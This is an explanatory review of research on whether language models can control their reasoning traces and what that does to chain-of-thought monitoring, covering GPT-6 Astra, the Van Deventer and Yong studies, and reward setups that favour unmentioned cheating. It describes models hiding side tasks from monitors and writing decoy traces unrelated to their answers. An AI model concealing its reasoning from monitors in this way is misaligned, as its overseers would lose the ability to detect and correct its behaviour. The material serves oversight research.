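The evidence for poor control comes from tests of instruction following. Researchers use these tests because it is hard to get a model to show how well it could deliberately conceal its reasoning. Most of the open-weight models described earlier do badly on them, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not. OpenAI ran it on CoT-Control and compared traces of similar length, since longer ones are harder to control. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The third premise is therefore no longer true of every leading model.

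### Reasoning that is easier to audit

Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, think reasoning that follows instructions helps oversight because it is easier to audit. They argue that models that ignore instructions about their reasoning are harder to debug and may hide spurious reasoning. They also expect a model whose reasoning follows the user's rules to be harder to derail with malicious prompts. ReasonIF doesn't test any of these claims.

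The two views disagree less than they seem to because they concern different cases. Kwon and colleagues consider a model that discloses more when a user asks it to. The argument for low steerability concerns a model that uses the same ability to disclose less, on its own initiative or because someone told it to. The claim about malicious prompts is doubtful, since a model that obeys instructions about its reasoning might obey an attacker's instructions too.

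### A comparison of twelve models

If control over the trace generally made models harder to monitor, the models that follow instructions best should be the hardest to monitor. Van Deventer and colleagues tested this with the same twelve models whose compliance they had measured. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + … + dₙ²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

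Here n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. The result is 1 if the order is the same on both measures and −1 if it is reversed.

The compliance scores had already suggested that adding something to the trace and leaving something out are partly separate abilities. Scores on the six instructions to add something or change the style all correlated positively with one another (0.13 to 0.88, mean 0.61), but their correlations with scores on the two omission instructions ranged from −0.66 to 0.05.

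The team then compared the models' compliance with their scores on six tests of monitorability from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers. In each test, a monitor reads the trace and some information about the task, but not the final answer. The table shows how compliance with each group of instructions correlated with the monitor's success. The last column gives the range of monitorability scores across the twelve models, where 1 is the best possible.

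| Test | What the monitor has to detect | Adding or restyling | Omitting | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA with hints | Whether a hint influenced the answer | 0.01 to 0.43 | −0.35 and −0.13 | 0.18–0.91 |
| WMDP | The influence of an incentive to answer wrongly | Mostly weak | Mostly weak | 0.03–0.92 |
| Memory Advice | The influence of stored facts about the user | Mostly weak | Mostly weak | 0.87–0.98 |
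| Scruples | The influence of a misleading moral suggestion | Positive | Positive | 0.00–0.22 |
| Flaky Tools | Whether the model will conceal that an image is missing | Mixed | Weakly negative | 0.44–0.82 |
| GPQA Physics | Which theorems the model used | 0.29 to 0.74 | −0.55 and −0.37 | 0.87–0.96 |

On GPQA Physics, models that were better at adding to or restyling their reasoning were easier to monitor, while models that were better at omitting things from it were harder to monitor. This would fit both views, since the first kind of control could help an auditor and the second could help a model conceal things. But the pattern is weaker on the hint questions and absent on Scruples, where models that complied better were easier to monitor for every instruction.

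Twelve models are also too few to establish such patterns. If two rankings agree perfectly and one model then moves from first to last place in one of them, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.54. With twelve models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.59, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so even the −0.55 on GPQA Physics is not significant. Eight instructions and six tests give 48 correlations, and two or three of them should pass that threshold by chance.

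Several of the tests barely distinguish between the models. All twelve score between 0.87 and 0.96 on GPQA Physics, where the uncertainty in a single score is as much as 0.08. Much of that ranking could be noise. On Scruples, six of the models score 0.00. On WMDP, Qwen3-32B scores 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.42.

The instructions may also measure the wrong kind of control. Van Deventer and colleagues point out that a model's score for adding or restyling depends partly on whether it can abandon its usual opening words, but it could write something misleading without changing its opening. A model can also avoid a given word and still reveal its plan in other words. The results are evidence against the rule that more control means less monitorability, but they don't show that any kind of control is safe.

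### Who controls the trace

The argument for low steerability applies to a model's control over its own trace, not to an outsider's ability to edit it. A model told to reason in capitals must choose the right tokens itself. When a program edits the trace, the program writes the new tokens and the model only has to continue from them.

A model can therefore have little control over its reasoning trace and still respond well to outside steering. In the earlier experiments, supplying the opening tokens steered models that mostly ignored the same instructions in the prompt, and interwhen corrects reasoning in whatever form the model writes it. A developer who wants both properties could avoid training models to obey instructions about their reasoning and rely on edits to the trace instead.

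Editing can still make a trace less useful as evidence. After an edit, some of the text is no longer the model's own, and a deleted sentence may have been the clearest sign of what the model intended. A system that edits traces can avoid this by saving the original text and marking every change.

### Training on steered traces

The distinction between outside edits and the model's own control may disappear if edited traces become training data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on traces that its monitor has edited. If the monitor had corrected multiplications, the model would learn better arithmetic. If the monitor had deleted remarks about cheating on a task, the model would learn to make fewer such remarks, but it would learn to cheat less only if the edits had also changed its actions.

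Reinforcement learning can create the same pressure through the reward. Suppose a correct result earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the company subtracts 0.5 whenever the monitor intervenes. The model makes four attempts at a task:

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes about it | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | +0.375 |
| Works honestly and succeeds | 1 | +0.375 |
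| Works honestly and fails | 0 | −0.625 |

Training would encourage unmentioned cheating as strongly as honest success. Using the monitor only after training would avoid this, as long as its interventions don't affect later training.

*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on training with rewritten traces. The researchers had GPT-5.5 rewrite GPT-OSS-20B's traces from 15,000 solved mathematics problems, each in the voice of a different character, such as a sceptical Sherlock Holmes or a deadpan rail scheduler. The rewriting was meant to preserve the reasoning, and none of the examples involved hiding anything. They then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on the new traces.

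The training improved more than the model's ability to imitate characters. On unfamiliar instructions, some of the largest gains were in avoiding given words and switching between upper and lower case. Training on style also improved omission, even though the two abilities were mostly unrelated or opposed across Van Deventer and colleagues' twelve models. Overall compliance was still only about 23%.

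To measure monitorability, Yong and colleagues gave the model a main task and a side task. The monitor saw the main task and the trace, and had to detect whether the model was also working on something else. The score is

g-mean² = (share of side-task runs flagged) × (share of ordinary runs not flagged)

A monitor scores 0 if it flags everything or flags nothing. Averaged over the tests, the score fell from 0.94 for the original model to 0.68 for the trained one, even though nobody had told the model to conceal the side task. If the monitor correctly passed 95% of ordinary runs both before and after training, it would have detected about 99% of the side tasks before and 72% after. In one coding example, the trained model completed both tasks but its trace covered only the main one, while the original model's trace covered both.

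Shorter traces and failed attempts can't fully explain the difference, because it remained when the team compared traces of the same length, and the score counts only runs in which the model completed the side task. But the experiment doesn't prove that better control caused the loss. Training on the rewritten traces may have separately improved control and taught the model to write more selectively. Yong and colleagues did not identify the mechanism.

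Training reduced monitorability less when the side task required written reasoning. The team selected physics questions that the model never solved in 20 attempts without reasoning, and others that it solved at least once. The trained model's monitorability was 0.07 below the original model's when the side task came from the harder group, and 0.16 below when it came from the easier group. A version of Kimi-K2.6 with the same kind of training was also easier to monitor on long agent tasks than on short ones.

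The trained model's control could also improve monitoring. When the model was prompted to state what had influenced its answer, its monitorability returned to about the original level on GPQA questions with hints and rose above that level on another test. This supports Kwon and colleagues' view that obedient reasoning can be easier to audit. However, Yong and colleagues caution that such prompts do not reliably protect against a model that is trying to mislead its monitor.

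Evidence from accidental pressure on reasoning traces is more reassuring. OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally graded the traces of several models, including GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure would make models harder to monitor. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

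None of these studies trained a model on traces that a monitor had corrected for safety. Rewriting every trace in a new voice changes far more text than occasional safety corrections would, but those corrections would target the content that another monitor relies on.

### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

A model's control over its trace can increase even when nobody trains for it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its trace and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found that Astra's control increased especially during reinforcement learning, although it is fairly confident that the training put no significant direct pressure on the traces. Yong and colleagues cite a later OpenAI study in which other models also gained control by learning from a more controllable model's traces.

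Most of the loss in monitorability comes from shorter traces, some of them empty, that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. The difference between Astra and Sol largely disappeared in three of the test settings when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, but it remained in two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the traces gave reasons that seemed independent of the opinion. However, when the monitor saw only actions and final answers, Astra's were more revealing than Sol's.

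Astra may be harder to monitor because it can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, rather than because it has better control over the reasoning it writes. OpenAI found that both abilities increased together. A model that can reach an answer without its trace can leave the trace empty or fill it with anything. When Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else, it wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. A monitor could not have explained the answer by reading that trace or changed the answer by correcting it.

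Astra and the model that Yong and colleagues trained both sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to, mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning. But Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the increase in control over reasoning in future models, and whether it could monitor a model's activations in addition to reading its trace. It says it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.
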